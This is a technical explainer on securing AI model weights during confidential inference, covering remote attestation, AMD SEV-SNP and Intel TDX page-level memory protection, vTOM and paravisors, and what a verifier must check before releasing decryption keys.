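# What a verifier must check in the remote attestation of confidential AI inference

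## What is protected, from whom, and how remote attestation works

Confidential computing is a family of hardware features that let a program run on someone else's machine without the machine's owner being able to read the program's memory. These features protect data while a processor is working on it, when ordinary disk and network encryption no longer helps. The processor sets up a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read, and can sign a statement of what it loaded there. In remote attestation, a distant party obtains that statement, checks it, and decides whether to send anything secret.

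In AI, the secret is often the model itself, which consists mostly of weights, the numbers produced by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Inference, which means running a trained model to get answers, usually happens on graphics processors (GPUs) in data centres that the developer may not own. The most important setup here combines a confidential VM with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine run as a trusted execution environment (TEE), using technology such as AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX.

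### The parties and the adversary

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes three parties. The model owner wants to hide the model's weights and architecture from the other two, and the user wants to do the same with prompts and answers. The infrastructure operator has no secrets of its own in this scheme, but wants to be able to assure the others that it cannot see theirs. The two kinds of secrecy are independent. For example, an operator can decrypt prompts at its front end and still run the model in a way that hides the weights from itself.

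One company may have two of these roles, and a developer that owns its data centres still has a use for the technology, because an intruder or a dishonest employee can take over a machine. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for confidential VMs adds another role, a key-release authority, which decides when a machine may receive the key to the weights. By default, NVIDIA does not trust that authority to administer the hosts. This separation makes sense because an administrator with both jobs could tamper with a machine and then approve the release of the key to it.

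The adversary is the host, meaning the operator and everything it controls outside the TEE: the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), the host operating system, firmware settings, attached devices and administrators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also assume the adversary fully controls the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights.

Availability is out of scope because the operator can always cut the power or refuse to start the VM. Side channels, meaning leaks through timing or cache use, are usually out of scope too. Designs differ on physical attack. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform built on Intel TDX and NVIDIA H200 GPUs and assumes an attacker who can probe the memory. NVIDIA, however, lists physical attack among the threats its confidential VMs do not protect against. These positions are in tension because the platform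 runs on NVIDIA's GPUs, so claiming that the whole platform resists physical attack goes further than NVIDIA does for the GPU.

NVIDIA excludes several other failures that hardware isolation cannot protect against: a malicious VM image from the model provider, vulnerable inference code, an application that logs its users' prompts, and a compromised key-release administrator. All of these are on the trusted side of the boundary. The hardware, firmware and software on that side, whose failure would break the protection, make up the trusted computing base (TCB), which is large for a confidential VM. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found that TDX is considerably easier to use for complex workloads than Intel's older SGX, which protects a single process, but that it requires trusting the VM's entire operating system and its services.

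A base that large can include software that lets an administrator read the protected data. Many operators manage their machines through Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises software across a cluster. According to Schambach and colleagues, a Kubernetes administrator can use an ordinary command, kubectl exec, to open a session inside a confidential VM and read data there as a privileged user. Memory encryption does not prevent this, even when it works as designed, because the administrator gets in through software inside the VM. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for confidential containers says that cluster administrators should not see weights "through normal platform control". Whether that is true depends on which commands the software inside the VM accepts, and a verifier can learn this only by identifying that software. In response, Schambach and colleagues release keys to an attested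 application instead of to the whole VM, and disable memory dumps in the guest's kernel.

### The path of the weights

Inference is mostly matrix multiplication, which hardware normally performs on unencrypted numbers. Homomorphic encryption allows computation directly on encrypted data, but Chrapek and colleagues put its overhead at up to 10,000 times, with simple image classification taking minutes. TEEs have far less overhead, though how much less is unsettled. The same team measured a throughput loss of 4 to 8% on NVIDIA H100 GPUs in confidential mode. Schambach and colleagues, running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H200, measured a gap of 35 to 63% between an ordinary VM and a TDX VM with a confidential GPU. The two results don't contradict each other, because the teams used different hardware and software, and both saw the loss shrink with larger batches. For planning a deployment,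 a loss of "a few per cent" is probably at the optimistic end of the range.

So plaintext weights must exist somewhere. In the usual design they go through five stages:

1. **Preparation.** Training normally ends outside any TEE, and the owner then holds plaintext weights in its own storage. The owner encrypts them for deployment. If it keeps the plaintext copy, a thief may find that copy the easier target, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying it where the risk is high.
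2. **On disk.** The host's storage holds only ciphertext. The host can copy it, and could read it years later if the key leaked or the cipher fell.
3. **In the confidential VM.** The host's software passes the ciphertext in. The VM presents attestation evidence to a key broker, a service that releases the decryption key only if the evidence satisfies its policy, and decrypts the weights. Plaintext now exists inside the processor. What the processor writes to the VM's private pages goes out to the memory chips encrypted again, under a key that belongs to the VM.
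4. **Across PCIe, the link to the GPU.** The VM encrypts the weights once more, with a key that it has negotiated with the GPU, and places them in a bounce buffer, a stretch of memory that the host can read. The cipher, as Schambach and colleagues describe it, is AES-256-GCM, which also detects tampering. The buffer and the link carry ciphertext.
5. **In the GPU.** The GPU decrypts the weights. From here on plaintext exists in the GPU's own memory as well as in its compute units, and the hardware blocks the host and other devices from reaching the protected region.

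Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two departures from this path. In the first, only the GPU can obtain the key, and the processor forwards ciphertext it cannot read, which removes the plaintext from stage 3. In the second, the GPU has no confidential mode and the operator attaches it to the processor's TEE, so the weights cross the link unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this second approach "not airtight".

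Keeping the weights "encrypted from the host" often refers to three different protections, and a verifier must check something different for each. In the first, memory holds ciphertext, so someone who reads the chips directly does not get the weights. The verifier must check that the VM keeps the weights on private pages. In the second, a link carries ciphertext, which protects the data in transit but not at either end. The verifier must check that the right GPU holds the other copy of the link key. In the third, the data are in plaintext and a hardware check blocks the host from reading them, so no encryption protects them if the check fails or someone bypasses it with a probe. The verifier must check that the GPU is in its confidential mode.

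### Attestation from the beginning

A model owner may want to know what software a remote machine has loaded. A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length (48 bytes for SHA-384), and in practice nobody can find two inputs that give the same value. If firmware hashes a piece of code before starting it, the resulting hash, called a measurement, identifies that code exactly. This can be done in layers, where boot code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel. Each layer records its measurement of the next layer before handing over control, and the next layer must not be able to alter the record about itself.

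An unsigned measurement that arrives through the host proves nothing, because the host could send any number. The hardware therefore signs the measurement with a private key that stays inside the protected hardware or firmware, and the verifier checks the signature with the matching public key. A certificate chain links that public key to the manufacturer. The manufacturer's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, and so on down to the key that signed the measurement. The verifier needs to hold only the manufacturer's public root key, which it obtains in advance.

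A signed report remains valid after the machine's software changes, so a host could save a good report, change the software, and present the old report again. To prevent this, the checking party sends a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once, and accepts only a signed report that contains it. A matching nonce proves only that the report was signed after the checking party chose the nonce. The measurements in the report may date from when the machine booted, and the machine's state can change just after the report is signed.

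*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force as RFC 9334, provides a common vocabulary for these exchanges. One of its use cases is a machine-learning model whose owner releases the decryption key only after a successful attestation. In confidential inference, the roles are roughly as follows.

| Role | What it supplies or does | In confidential inference |
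|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence: signed claims about its hardware, software and settings | The confidential VM and the GPU |
| Endorser | Produces endorsements: statements, often certificates, that the device can measure and sign reliably | AMD or Intel, and NVIDIA |
| Reference value provider | Publishes the measurements to expect | The chip makers for firmware, the builder of the VM image for the rest |
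| Verifier | Appraises the evidence under an appraisal policy and issues an attestation result | An attestation service, run by the model owner or by someone it trusts |
| Relying party | Applies its own policy to the result and acts on it | The key broker |

An appraisal policy is a set of rules, and few useful policies consist only of exact matches. Birkholz and colleagues list checks for equality with a reference value, falling in a range, membership in a set, and consistency with other claims. A verifier should check a kernel measurement for equality or set membership, and a firmware version against a minimum. Someone has to write rules that cover bad configurations, because validly signed evidence of a bad configuration will pass a policy that does not mention it.

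The messages can travel by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result, and shows that result to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier. One service can also act as both verifier and relying party, in which case the key broker reads the evidence directly.

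A confidential VM with a GPU is a composite device in the RFC's terms, meaning that each part produces its own evidence and a lead attester collects it. In the arrangement Schambach and colleagues describe for NVIDIA's GPUs, software inside the confidential VM challenges the GPU with a nonce. A remote model owner who accepts that check is trusting the software to have done it properly, so the owner first has to establish what that software is.

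### Why security planners ask for it

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sets out five security levels for AI developers, based partly on interviews with about thirty experts. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, and level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. "Confidential computing (when available)" first appears at level 4. RAND reported that the experts overwhelmingly agreed on its importance, but called it "still nascent and not production-ready" as of mid-2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes its terminology from these levels, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the framework to research know-how.

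RAND attaches three conditions, and the usual design meets some better than others. First, the TEE must include protection against physical attack, which RAND noted that GPU implementations lacked. Second, the key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and stay there. Taken literally, this rules out stage 3 above, where an outside broker sends in the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read it as effectively requiring the key service to run inside the TEE as well. They concede that this is hard on VM-based systems without persistent storage, where the service would have to stay up permanently and keep its keys in encrypted memory. Third, the TEE must run only prespecified, audited and signed code that outputs nothing but the model's responses. Attestation helps most directly with this condition, because it lets an owner check that the running code is the code the auditors read,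 though not how well they reviewed it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic derive the same requirement from the parties' distrust of each other. Before releasing any key, the model owner needs to confirm that it has authorised the workload requesting the weights. Without attestation, it would have to rely on the operator's assurance.

### Four questions for the verifier

Whatever the processor and the GPU, the verifier has to answer four questions before the key goes out.

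1. **Is the hardware genuine and patched?** The certificate chain deals with the first half. The second half depends on the firmware versions in the evidence and on a policy that rejects the ones with known flaws, because a genuine chip with old firmware may still produce a valid signature.
2. **Is the memory boundary where it should be?** Some memory has to remain readable by the host, the bounce buffer for one. The verifier needs grounds for believing that plaintext weights never land there, and that the GPU's own memory is closed to the host.
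3. **Is the software the expected one?** The verifier compares the measurements with reference values. The answer bears on the memory boundary too, since software inside the VM takes part in deciding what it shares with the host.
4. **Is this the machine at the other end of the connection?** A host could relay authentic evidence from a healthy machine while a different one waits for the key. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the TEE includes a fresh public key in its signed attestation document, and the key service encrypts the weight key to that public key, so that only the holder of the matching private key can open it.

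## Encryption chosen page by page

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX both set the memory boundary by deciding page by page what to encrypt. A page is the unit in which a processor allocates memory, usually 4 KB. Each page has a tag that selects an encryption key, which for a private page is the confidential VM's own key. A VM keeps most of its pages private. It uses shared pages for data that the host or a device must read, such as network packets, disk blocks and the ciphertext in the GPU's bounce buffer.

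A shared page is one that the host can read, though it may still be encrypted on the memory chip. According to *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* in Communications of the ACM, an AMD machine may leave shared pages unencrypted or encrypt them with a key that belongs to the hypervisor. If they are encrypted, a thief who removes the memory chips finds ciphertext, but the host can still read the pages.

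### One memory access, from guest address to memory chip

When an inference program in a confidential VM reads a weight, the processor translates the weight's virtual address twice. The guest operating system writes the first set of page tables, which turn the virtual address into a guest physical address, which the VM uses as if it were a real memory location. A second set turns this into a system physical address, the real location in the machine's memory. On an ordinary server, the host writes the second set because it has to divide the machine's memory among its VMs.

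During translation, the processor picks up the tag and checks whether this VM may use the page. If one of the processor's caches, which hold plaintext, already has a copy of the weight, the read ends there. Otherwise the request goes to a memory controller, which contains an encryption engine. The engine takes the ciphertext from the memory chip, decrypts it with the key the tag selected, and returns the plaintext. A write follows the same route in reverse.

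Encryption stops the host from reading the weights, but the host can still interfere with the encrypted memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (AMD, 2020) lists four ways: the host can overwrite the ciphertext with junk, put back an old copy of it (replay), place two guest pages on the same physical page (aliasing), or switch the physical page behind a guest address (remapping). None of these reveals the weights directly. AMD notes that the damage is hard to predict because it depends on what the software inside the VM does with the wrong data. For example, a replayed page might restore a setting from before the guest switched off a debugging console. AMD's earlier products, SEV and SEV-ES, encrypted memory but prevented none of the four, because AMD assumed that the hypervisor might have bugs but was not malicious.

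### AMD SEV-SNP: the C-bit, the reverse map table and page validation

On an AMD machine the tag is the C-bit, a bit in each entry of the guest's page tables. The guest sets it to 1 for a private page and to 0 for a shared one. When the C-bit is 1, the engine in the memory controller encrypts the page with a random key, which the hardware generated for this VM at boot and software cannot read. The cipher is AES with a 128-bit key, or a 256-bit key starting with the fourth generation of AMD's EPYC server processors. The same plaintext gives different ciphertext at different addresses.

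The Linux kernel documentation's *AMD Memory Encryption* explains that the hardware always treats instructions and the guest's page tables as private, regardless of the C-bit. A wrong C-bit can therefore expose data, including weights, to the host, but not the page tables.

The host still writes the second set of page tables, so SEV-SNP checks its work against the reverse map table (RMP). This table has one 16-byte entry for each 4 KB page of physical memory that a VM might use, about 4 GB of entries for a terabyte. Ordinary page tables lead from a guest address to a physical page. The RMP leads back, from the physical page to its owner. AMD (2022), in a progress report on SEV-SNP development, lists the main fields of an entry:

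- whether the page belongs to a guest or to the host
- which guest owns it
- the guest physical address at which it should appear
- whether the guest has validated it

The processor and the unit that translates addresses for devices both look up the entry at the end of each translation. When a guest accesses a private page, the entry must list that guest as the owner and contain the guest address that the processor has just translated. If either differs, the processor denies the access and raises an exception. The check also fails if the host swaps two pages of the same VM, because each physical page is then mapped at the wrong guest address.

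The processor checks every write by the host and raises a page fault if the page belongs to a guest. It does not check the host's reads, because a read returns only ciphertext. In the 2020 design, software on the host can therefore watch a private page's ciphertext change, although it cannot decrypt it. AMD (2026) has since described RMPOPT, which improves speed by letting the host skip the write check for 1 GB regions that hold no SEV-SNP guest memory. The host still cannot write to pages that a guest owns.

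Software cannot write to the RMP directly. The host changes entries with a special instruction, RMPUPDATE, which allows only changes that follow fixed rules. The table also needs protection while the machine is setting it up. In *RMPocalypse*, Schlüter and Shinde (2025) broke SEV-SNP at that stage.

The RMP records one guest address for each physical page, but two physical pages can have the same guest address in their entries. A host could prepare two such pages and switch between them. SEV-SNP prevents this with the guest's help. When the host assigns a page with RMPUPDATE, the hardware clears the entry's validated bit, and the guest cannot use the page as private memory until it sets the bit with the PVALIDATE instruction. Only the guest can set the bit, and only for its own pages.

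The guest must also never validate the same guest address twice, a rule that the hardware does not enforce. AMD suggests that the guest either validate all its memory at boot and refuse to validate any more, except memory that the host adds to a running VM, or keep a list of what it has validated. If the guest follows this rule, each guest address maps to exactly one physical page, and reading a private page either returns what the guest last wrote there or raises an exception.

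### Intel TDX: the shared bit, the secure page tables and the KeyID

Intel's design, TDX, relies on an additional piece of trusted software called the TDX module, which sits between the host and each confidential VM, or trust domain. Intel supplies the module, which runs in its own processor mode, SEAM. The host can request that the module create a trust domain or add memory to one, but it cannot read the module's data. Intel's *TDX Module Base Architecture Specification* (2025) describes how the module manages private pages.

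The tag here is the shared bit, the top bit of the guest physical address. Intel's *TD-Scope Metadata* puts it at bit 47 or bit 51, depending on a setting that the host supplies when it creates the trust domain. An access is private if the bit is 0 and shared if it is 1.

Because the shared bit is part of the address, it divides the guest's addresses into two halves. With the bit at position 47, every address below 128 terabytes is private and every address from there up is shared. This boundary divides addresses rather than memory, and most addresses in either half have no page behind them. The guest decides for each page whether to use it through a private address or a shared one, so neighbouring pages in a program's view can differ, just as they can with the C-bit.

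The two halves use different second-stage page tables. For a shared address, the processor uses tables in the host's memory, which the host can edit freely. For a private address, it uses the secure page tables (Intel calls them the Secure EPT), which the TDX module maintains and encrypts with the trust domain's own key. To add a page to these tables, the host must call the module. The module checks its own record of physical pages to confirm that the page is free, and checks that the guest address is unoccupied, before it adds the mapping and records the page's owner.

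The host can choose the contents of a private page only while it is building the trust domain, before the measurement of initial memory is final. A page that the host adds later stays pending until the guest accepts it, much as an AMD guest validates a page. To remove a page that is in use, the host must first block new translations to it and then interrupt the processors running the trust domain, so that none of them keeps using an old cached translation.

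Once the processor has the physical address, it writes a KeyID into the upper bits. The KeyID is an index into a table of keys in the memory controller, and software cannot read that table. *Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* (Intel, 2026) explains how the hardware prevents the host from using private KeyIDs. On a processor with 52-bit physical addresses that sets aside four bits for KeyIDs, three of them for TDX, the top three bits of the address are reserved outside SEAM, so the host's software cannot form a valid address containing a private KeyID.

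A KeyID selects the encryption engine's key, but a host could still use a shared KeyID to read ciphertext from a private page or overwrite the page. TDX therefore stores an ownership bit for each 64-byte cache line. A write with a private KeyID sets the bit to 1, and a write with a shared KeyID clears it to 0. Some platforms keep the bit in the spare memory that holds error-correcting codes, and others keep it in a separate table. On a later read, the memory controller compares the bit with the type of KeyID in the request.

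Intel also treats reads and writes differently, but in nearly the opposite way to AMD. A host that reads a private line gets a fixed pattern instead of ciphertext. If the host overwrites a full private line, the hardware allows the write and clears the line's ownership bit. The guest's next read of that line then fails because the bit no longer marks it as private. An Intel host can therefore damage a private page with ordinary writes, which an AMD host cannot do, but the failed read prevents the guest from using the damaged data.

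### Logical and cryptographic integrity

The ownership bit shows what kind of KeyID last wrote a line, but not whether the contents have changed since then, for instance because someone tampered with the memory chip. Intel therefore offers two modes. Logical integrity uses only the ownership bit, while cryptographic integrity also adds a message authentication code to each cache line. The hardware computes this short value with a secret key when it writes the line and recomputes it when it reads the line.

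The authentication code covers the ciphertext, the ownership bit and a value that depends on the key and the physical address, so a line moved from elsewhere in memory fails the check. Intel's paper gives the code's length as 28 bits in some places and 29 in others. At 28 bits, a random change would pass about once in 268 million attempts.

The following table combines the read results Intel lists for the two modes. Poison is a marker on returned data that causes an error when the processor tries to use that data.

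| KeyID in the read request | Ownership bit | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 1 | Decrypted data | Decrypted data if the code matches; otherwise a fixed pattern with poison |
| Private | 0 | Fixed pattern with poison | Fixed pattern with poison |
| Shared | 0 | Decrypted data | Decrypted data, unless integrity is on for this KeyID and the code does not match; then a fixed pattern with poison |
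| Shared | 1 | Fixed pattern, no new poison | Fixed pattern; new poison only if integrity is on for this KeyID |

Intel's paper is slightly inconsistent about the last row. According to its text, a host read of a private line adds no poison, but its table for cryptographic integrity shows that the read does add poison when the shared KeyID has integrity enabled. The host gets no ciphertext in either case, so the difference hardly matters for the secrecy of the weights.

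The paper also sets out which attacks each mode should stop:

| Attack on private memory | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Software reads it | Stopped | Stopped |
| Software alters it | Stopped | Stopped, with better protection against Rowhammer |
| Software replays old contents | Stopped | Stopped |
| Physical attacker reads it | Partly stopped | Partly stopped |
| Physical attacker alters it | Not stopped | Partly stopped |
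| Physical attacker replays old contents | Not stopped | Not stopped |

Rowhammer is an attack in which software reads one row of memory cells so often that bits flip in a neighbouring row. The attacker never writes to the target row, so checking who writes to memory doesn't detect the attack, but an authentication code can still detect the change.

Against a physical attacker, neither mode fully protects even the secrecy of the data. Under a given key, AES-XTS always encrypts the same 16-byte block at the same address to the same ciphertext, so someone who records the memory bus over time can see when a value returns and build a dictionary for each block. Intel claims confidentiality only against an attacker who sees the ciphertext once. Weights are probably among the safer data, since they stay the same after loading and an attacker would have to guess eight 16-bit weights at a time. Prompts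 and intermediate results are more exposed because they change constantly. In its own table, Intel does not promise to stop the probing attacker that Schambach and colleagues assume.

SEV-SNP's integrity protection resembles Intel's logical mode, because the RMP controls who may write to a page but does not authenticate its contents. AMD's threat model excludes attacks on the memory bus of a running machine. Both companies' checks rely on physical addresses, so they can fail if two addresses map to the same memory cells.

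Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) is a third example of per-page assignment. A granule protection table assigns each granule of physical memory, typically 4 KB, to one of four worlds: normal, secure, realm or root. Confidential VMs run in the realm world. The host runs in the normal world, from which the processor blocks access to realm granules. The table does not distinguish between confidential VMs, so a small trusted program, the Realm Management Monitor, isolates them from one another through the page tables it manages for each.

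### A page shared by mistake, and a page moved by the host

An 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights takes up 16 GB, or about 3.9 million pages. Suppose the confidential VM has received the key and is about to decrypt the weights into memory, but a faulty driver has marked one of the destination pages as shared.

On an AMD machine, the driver has cleared the page's C-bit and asked the host to take the page back, and a hostile host complies. The guest then writes 2,048 weights to the page. The RMP check passes, because an SEV-SNP guest may write to a host-owned page when the C-bit is 0. The encryption engine does not use the VM's key, so the host can read the weights. On an Intel machine, the guest writes to an address with the shared bit set. The processor uses the host's page tables and a shared KeyID, and the ownership bit becomes 0. When the host reads the line, it gets decrypted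 data, as in the third row of the table of read results. Neither machine raises an error, because the hardware carried out the guest's instruction correctly and has no information about what the bytes mean.

The leak happens when the guest writes plaintext through a shared address. If the weights were already on a private page and the driver changed only the tag, the host still could not read them. On an AMD machine they would remain encrypted under the VM's key, and on an Intel machine the shared address would lead to whatever page the host had placed there.

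If one page of the model is wrongly shared with the host, a thief could do little with such a tiny part. The same mistake in a staging buffer would be much worse. A loader often decrypts a file piece by piece into one small buffer and copies each piece to its final place. If that buffer is shared, the host can read the entire model as it passes through, even though only a few pages are shared. The number of shared pages is therefore a poor measure of how much has leaked.

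Suppose that all the tags are right, and the host instead attacks a page of weights by trying to remap guest address A from physical page X to page Y. On an AMD machine, the host can edit the second-stage tables directly, but the check fails if the RMP entry for Y has a different owner or guest address. The host can make both match by first using RMPUPDATE to assign Y to the same guest at address A. However, RMPUPDATE clears the validated bit, so the guest's next access to the page causes an exception.

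A correct guest has a record that it already validated A, so it concludes that it is under attack and can shut itself down. A careless guest might respond to the exception by running PVALIDATE on the new page and continuing. The host could then switch A between X and Y, and the guest would find only some of the data it had written. Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview* therefore attributes the security of SEV-SNP to the hardware and guest software together.

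On an Intel machine, the host cannot edit the secure page tables. It can request that the TDX module map Y at address A, but the module rejects the request because A already has a page. If the host removes X through the proper calls and then adds Y, the new page stays pending until the guest accepts it. Touching the page before then causes an exception in the guest or an exit to the host, depending on the configuration. The module provides more of this protection than AMD's hardware does, but as on AMD, a guest should not accept a page again at an address where it was already keeping data.

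The host could also write directly to page X instead of remapping. AMD's processor would block the write with a page fault. Intel's would allow it, but the guest's next read of the damaged lines would return poison. The write would destroy some weights and perhaps stop the VM.

### What this requires of the verifier

A verifier cannot check the tags directly, because no attestation report lists how the guest has tagged its pages. A VM with a terabyte of memory has about 268 million pages, and a list of their tags would soon be out of date because the guest changes tags whenever it sets up or releases a buffer for a device. The launch measurement covers only the initial pages, and according to Intel's specification, most of a guest's code and data arrives later. AMD's secure processor, a separate controller on the chip, measures the initial pages along with their guest addresses and types,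 and Intel's module records where the initial private pages go.

The verifier therefore has to check what determines the tags, starting with whether the right feature is active. On AMD, this must be SEV-SNP, because SEV and SEV-ES encrypt the weights just as well but have no RMP. On Intel, it must be a genuine trust domain under a TDX module that the verifier accepts.

The verifier must then decide what kind of integrity protection it needs. If the model owner worries only about hostile software, SEV-SNP or either of Intel's modes may be enough. If the owner wants to be able to detect tampering with the memory chips, SEV-SNP and logical integrity are not enough, and cryptographic integrity only partly meets that need. A verifier should not assume that a TDX machine uses cryptographic integrity. Only some Intel processors offer it, and an operator may leave it off because it takes up space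 that would otherwise hold error-correcting codes.

A remote verifier cannot easily find out which mode is on. Intel's *Memory Encryption Technologies Specification* (2026) describes processor registers that list the available algorithms, with and without integrity. Software on the machine can read these registers, but a remote party asking the host for them would get only unsigned values. Intel's paper on the two modes does not explain how a remote verifier can tell them apart. An owner whose policy requires cryptographic integrity should find signed evidence of it before treating the requirement as met.

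The verifier must still check the software that sets the tags. According to *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024), the guest's firmware configures private memory when the VM starts. The kernel then takes over, and drivers request shared buffers for their devices. A Linux kernel patch for TDX, archived on Patchew, gives the guest one call to ask the host to remap an address range and another to accept a private page. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* likewise describes the guest as controlling whether its accesses are private or shared.

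Matching measurements identify the firmware, kernel and drivers, but someone still has to read their code. Misono and colleagues note that the trusted software in a confidential VM typically runs to millions of lines, far more than anyone will review for this purpose. A reviewer can narrow the task by finding where the guest changes a page's tag and by following the plaintext weights from decryption to the GPU driver. The reviewer should also check how the guest responds to an unexpected validation error, since a wrong response undoes the protection against remapping.

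On AMD machines, a less obvious item to review is how the guest firmware locates the C-bit in page table entries. The guest learns the bit's position from CPUID, an instruction that reports the processor's features, but hypervisors usually intercept CPUID and supply the answers themselves. SEV-SNP has an optional service that lets the secure processor vet those answers, either on request or in a special page it prepares at launch. If the firmware doesn't use this service, the host has some influence over how pages are tagged for encryption.

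The guest's kernel may not be the most privileged software in the VM. SEV-SNP can divide a VM into four privilege levels, and only software at level 0, the highest, may run PVALIDATE. A kernel at a lower level has to ask the program at level 0 to validate pages for it. That program can also set a boundary, vTOM, that replaces the C-bit. A verifier that identifies only the kernel therefore misses the software that decides which pages are private.

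## Encryption chosen by address range

A processor can also encrypt data at addresses on one side of a boundary and not on the other, regardless of the tags in the page tables. SEV-SNP has an optional mode that does this, called virtual top of memory (vTOM). Intel's SGX stores secret data in one reserved range of physical memory, while Intel's whole-memory encryption can leave one range unencrypted.

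The boundary fixes how the processor treats an address, but software still decides which data to put there, and a vTOM guest still converts pages between private and shared while it runs. Both facts limit how much a verifier gains from checking a single number instead of the tags on millions of pages.

### The vTOM rule

SEV-SNP stores the state of each virtual processor, including its register contents, in a protected structure called the VMSA. The VMSA also holds the two settings that control vTOM. Bit 1 of the SEV_FEATURES field turns vTOM on, and the VIRTUAL_TOM field holds the boundary as a guest physical address.

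Under the rule in AMD's Architecture Programmer's Manual, the processor does not take the C-bit for a data access from the guest's page tables. It uses an effective C-bit of 1 (private) if the address is below VIRTUAL_TOM and 0 (shared) if the address is at or above it. The Linux maintainer Borislav Petkov quotes this passage of the manual in Kelley (2022), a mailing-list exchange with a Microsoft engineer about Linux's support for the mode.

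The guest must leave the C-bit at 0 in its own page tables. In *swiotlb* (2021), a thread on the Linux kernel mailing list, Tom Lendacky of AMD explains that only the address relative to the boundary matters. Linux normally stores the C-bit's position in a variable and uses it to set the bit in page table entries. Lendacky warns that setting this variable in a vTOM guest would cause problems.

A vTOM guest reaches its shared pages through addresses above the boundary. In the configuration Kelley and Petkov discuss, guest physical addresses are 47 bits long and the boundary is 0x400000000000, which is 2^46 bytes, or 64 TiB. A VM with a few hundred gigabytes of memory fits far below that. To use the page at address A as a shared page, the guest sets the top address bit in its page table entry, making the address A + 2^46. The host's page tables then map that address to the shared page.

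With the boundary in this position, the top bit works like Intel's shared bit and has the opposite meaning to the C-bit. This gives vTOM the safer default when kernel code creates a page table entry without considering encryption. In a vTOM guest, such code produces an ordinary low address, which is private, whereas in a guest that uses the C-bit, the bit stays at 0 and the entry gives shared access.

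### Why Hyper-V pairs the mode with a paravisor

An ordinary operating system cannot start inside an SEV-SNP VM without changes. It has to manage the C-bit, validate its memory, and handle #VC, an exception the processor raises when the guest does something that needs the hypervisor's help. vTOM removes only the need to manage the C-bit. Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor, therefore combines vTOM with a paravisor, a privileged program inside the VM that does much of the remaining work for the operating system.

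The Linux kernel documentation's *Confidential Computing VMs* explains how the paravisor and the guest operating system share the work. The paravisor runs at privilege level 0 and the guest at level 2. The paravisor starts first and sets up the VM's memory as private, which spares Linux some difficult steps early in its boot. Hyper-V sends #VC exceptions to the paravisor instead of the kernel. The paravisor also emulates some devices, including a TPM (a security chip that stores keys and measurements), and stops a malicious hypervisor from injecting interrupts when the processor's rules forbid them.

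In the LKML thread, Lendacky had described vTOM as meant for relatively unmodified guests. Another developer objected that Linux already had extensive support for running in a confidential VM and asked why it couldn't use the C-bit. In the later exchange, Kelley explained that AMD offers two schemes and the hypervisor selects one. He said Hyper-V uses vTOM because Windows and Linux guests then need only modest changes, with the paravisor handling the rest. Any hypervisor could use the mode, he added, but to his knowledge KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, did not support it.

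Kelley's reasons matter more to a cloud provider than to a model owner. The owner must also trust the paravisor, which has more power inside the VM than the kernel does and may come from the company that the owner wants to keep away from the weights. Microsoft's Azure, for example, uses OpenHCL, a paravisor that Microsoft develops. OpenHCL's source code is public, so an auditor can review it, and a measurement can then tie a running VM to the reviewed version.

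The owner also can't review the paravisor separately from the kernel. According to the Linux kernel documentation, there is no standard list of the services a paravisor might provide, and no standard way for a guest to query them. Linux hard-codes Hyper-V's division of tasks between the paravisor and the guest. A verifier should therefore approve specific combinations of paravisor and kernel, since a kernel written to leave a task to the paravisor won't perform it itself.

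Intel machines can now have a paravisor too, although Kelley wrote in 2022 that TDX did not really have a way to use one. The current documentation describes a paravisor that runs in a trust domain, with the guest operating system in a second VM nested inside it. In this setup, TDX's shared bit serves the same purpose as vTOM.

### How a page crosses the boundary

Suppose a network driver in a vTOM guest on Hyper-V needs a shared buffer. The kernel and the paravisor convert the pages together:

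1. The kernel marks the pages as "not present" in its page tables, so any attempt to use them causes a page fault.
2. The kernel calls the paravisor, which coordinates the conversion and informs the hypervisor.
3. The kernel marks the pages as present again, with page table entries that now contain addresses above the boundary.

The first step, marking the page as not present, prevents a problem that the paravisor creates. A Linux function called load_unaligned_zeropad() reads several bytes at a time and can read into a neighbouring page, which may be partway through a conversion. Linux would normally handle the resulting exception in its own #VC handler, but here the exception goes to the paravisor, which has no architectural way to pass it back. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a page marked as not present instead causes an ordinary page fault, which the kernel can handle itself.

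Once a page is shared, the guest must be careful what it writes there. Hyper-V guests communicate with most of their virtual devices through VMBus, a message channel that normally uses shared memory. The kernel must fill unused fields with zeros before it copies a message into that memory, or leftover kernel data would go to the host. Even a 32-byte leak could expose the model's weights, because it could contain a 256-bit decryption key and the host already has the encrypted weights on its disks.

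The host could alter an incoming message in the VMBus buffer after the guest has checked it, so the kernel copies each message into private memory and checks the copy.

A newer version of this channel reduces how much the guest has to share. *Confidential VMBus* (Kisel, 2025) presents Linux patches that let the guest exchange messages through private memory with the paravisor, which then deals with the device. Kisel writes that neither the host nor the hypervisor can read the data unless the guest shares it.

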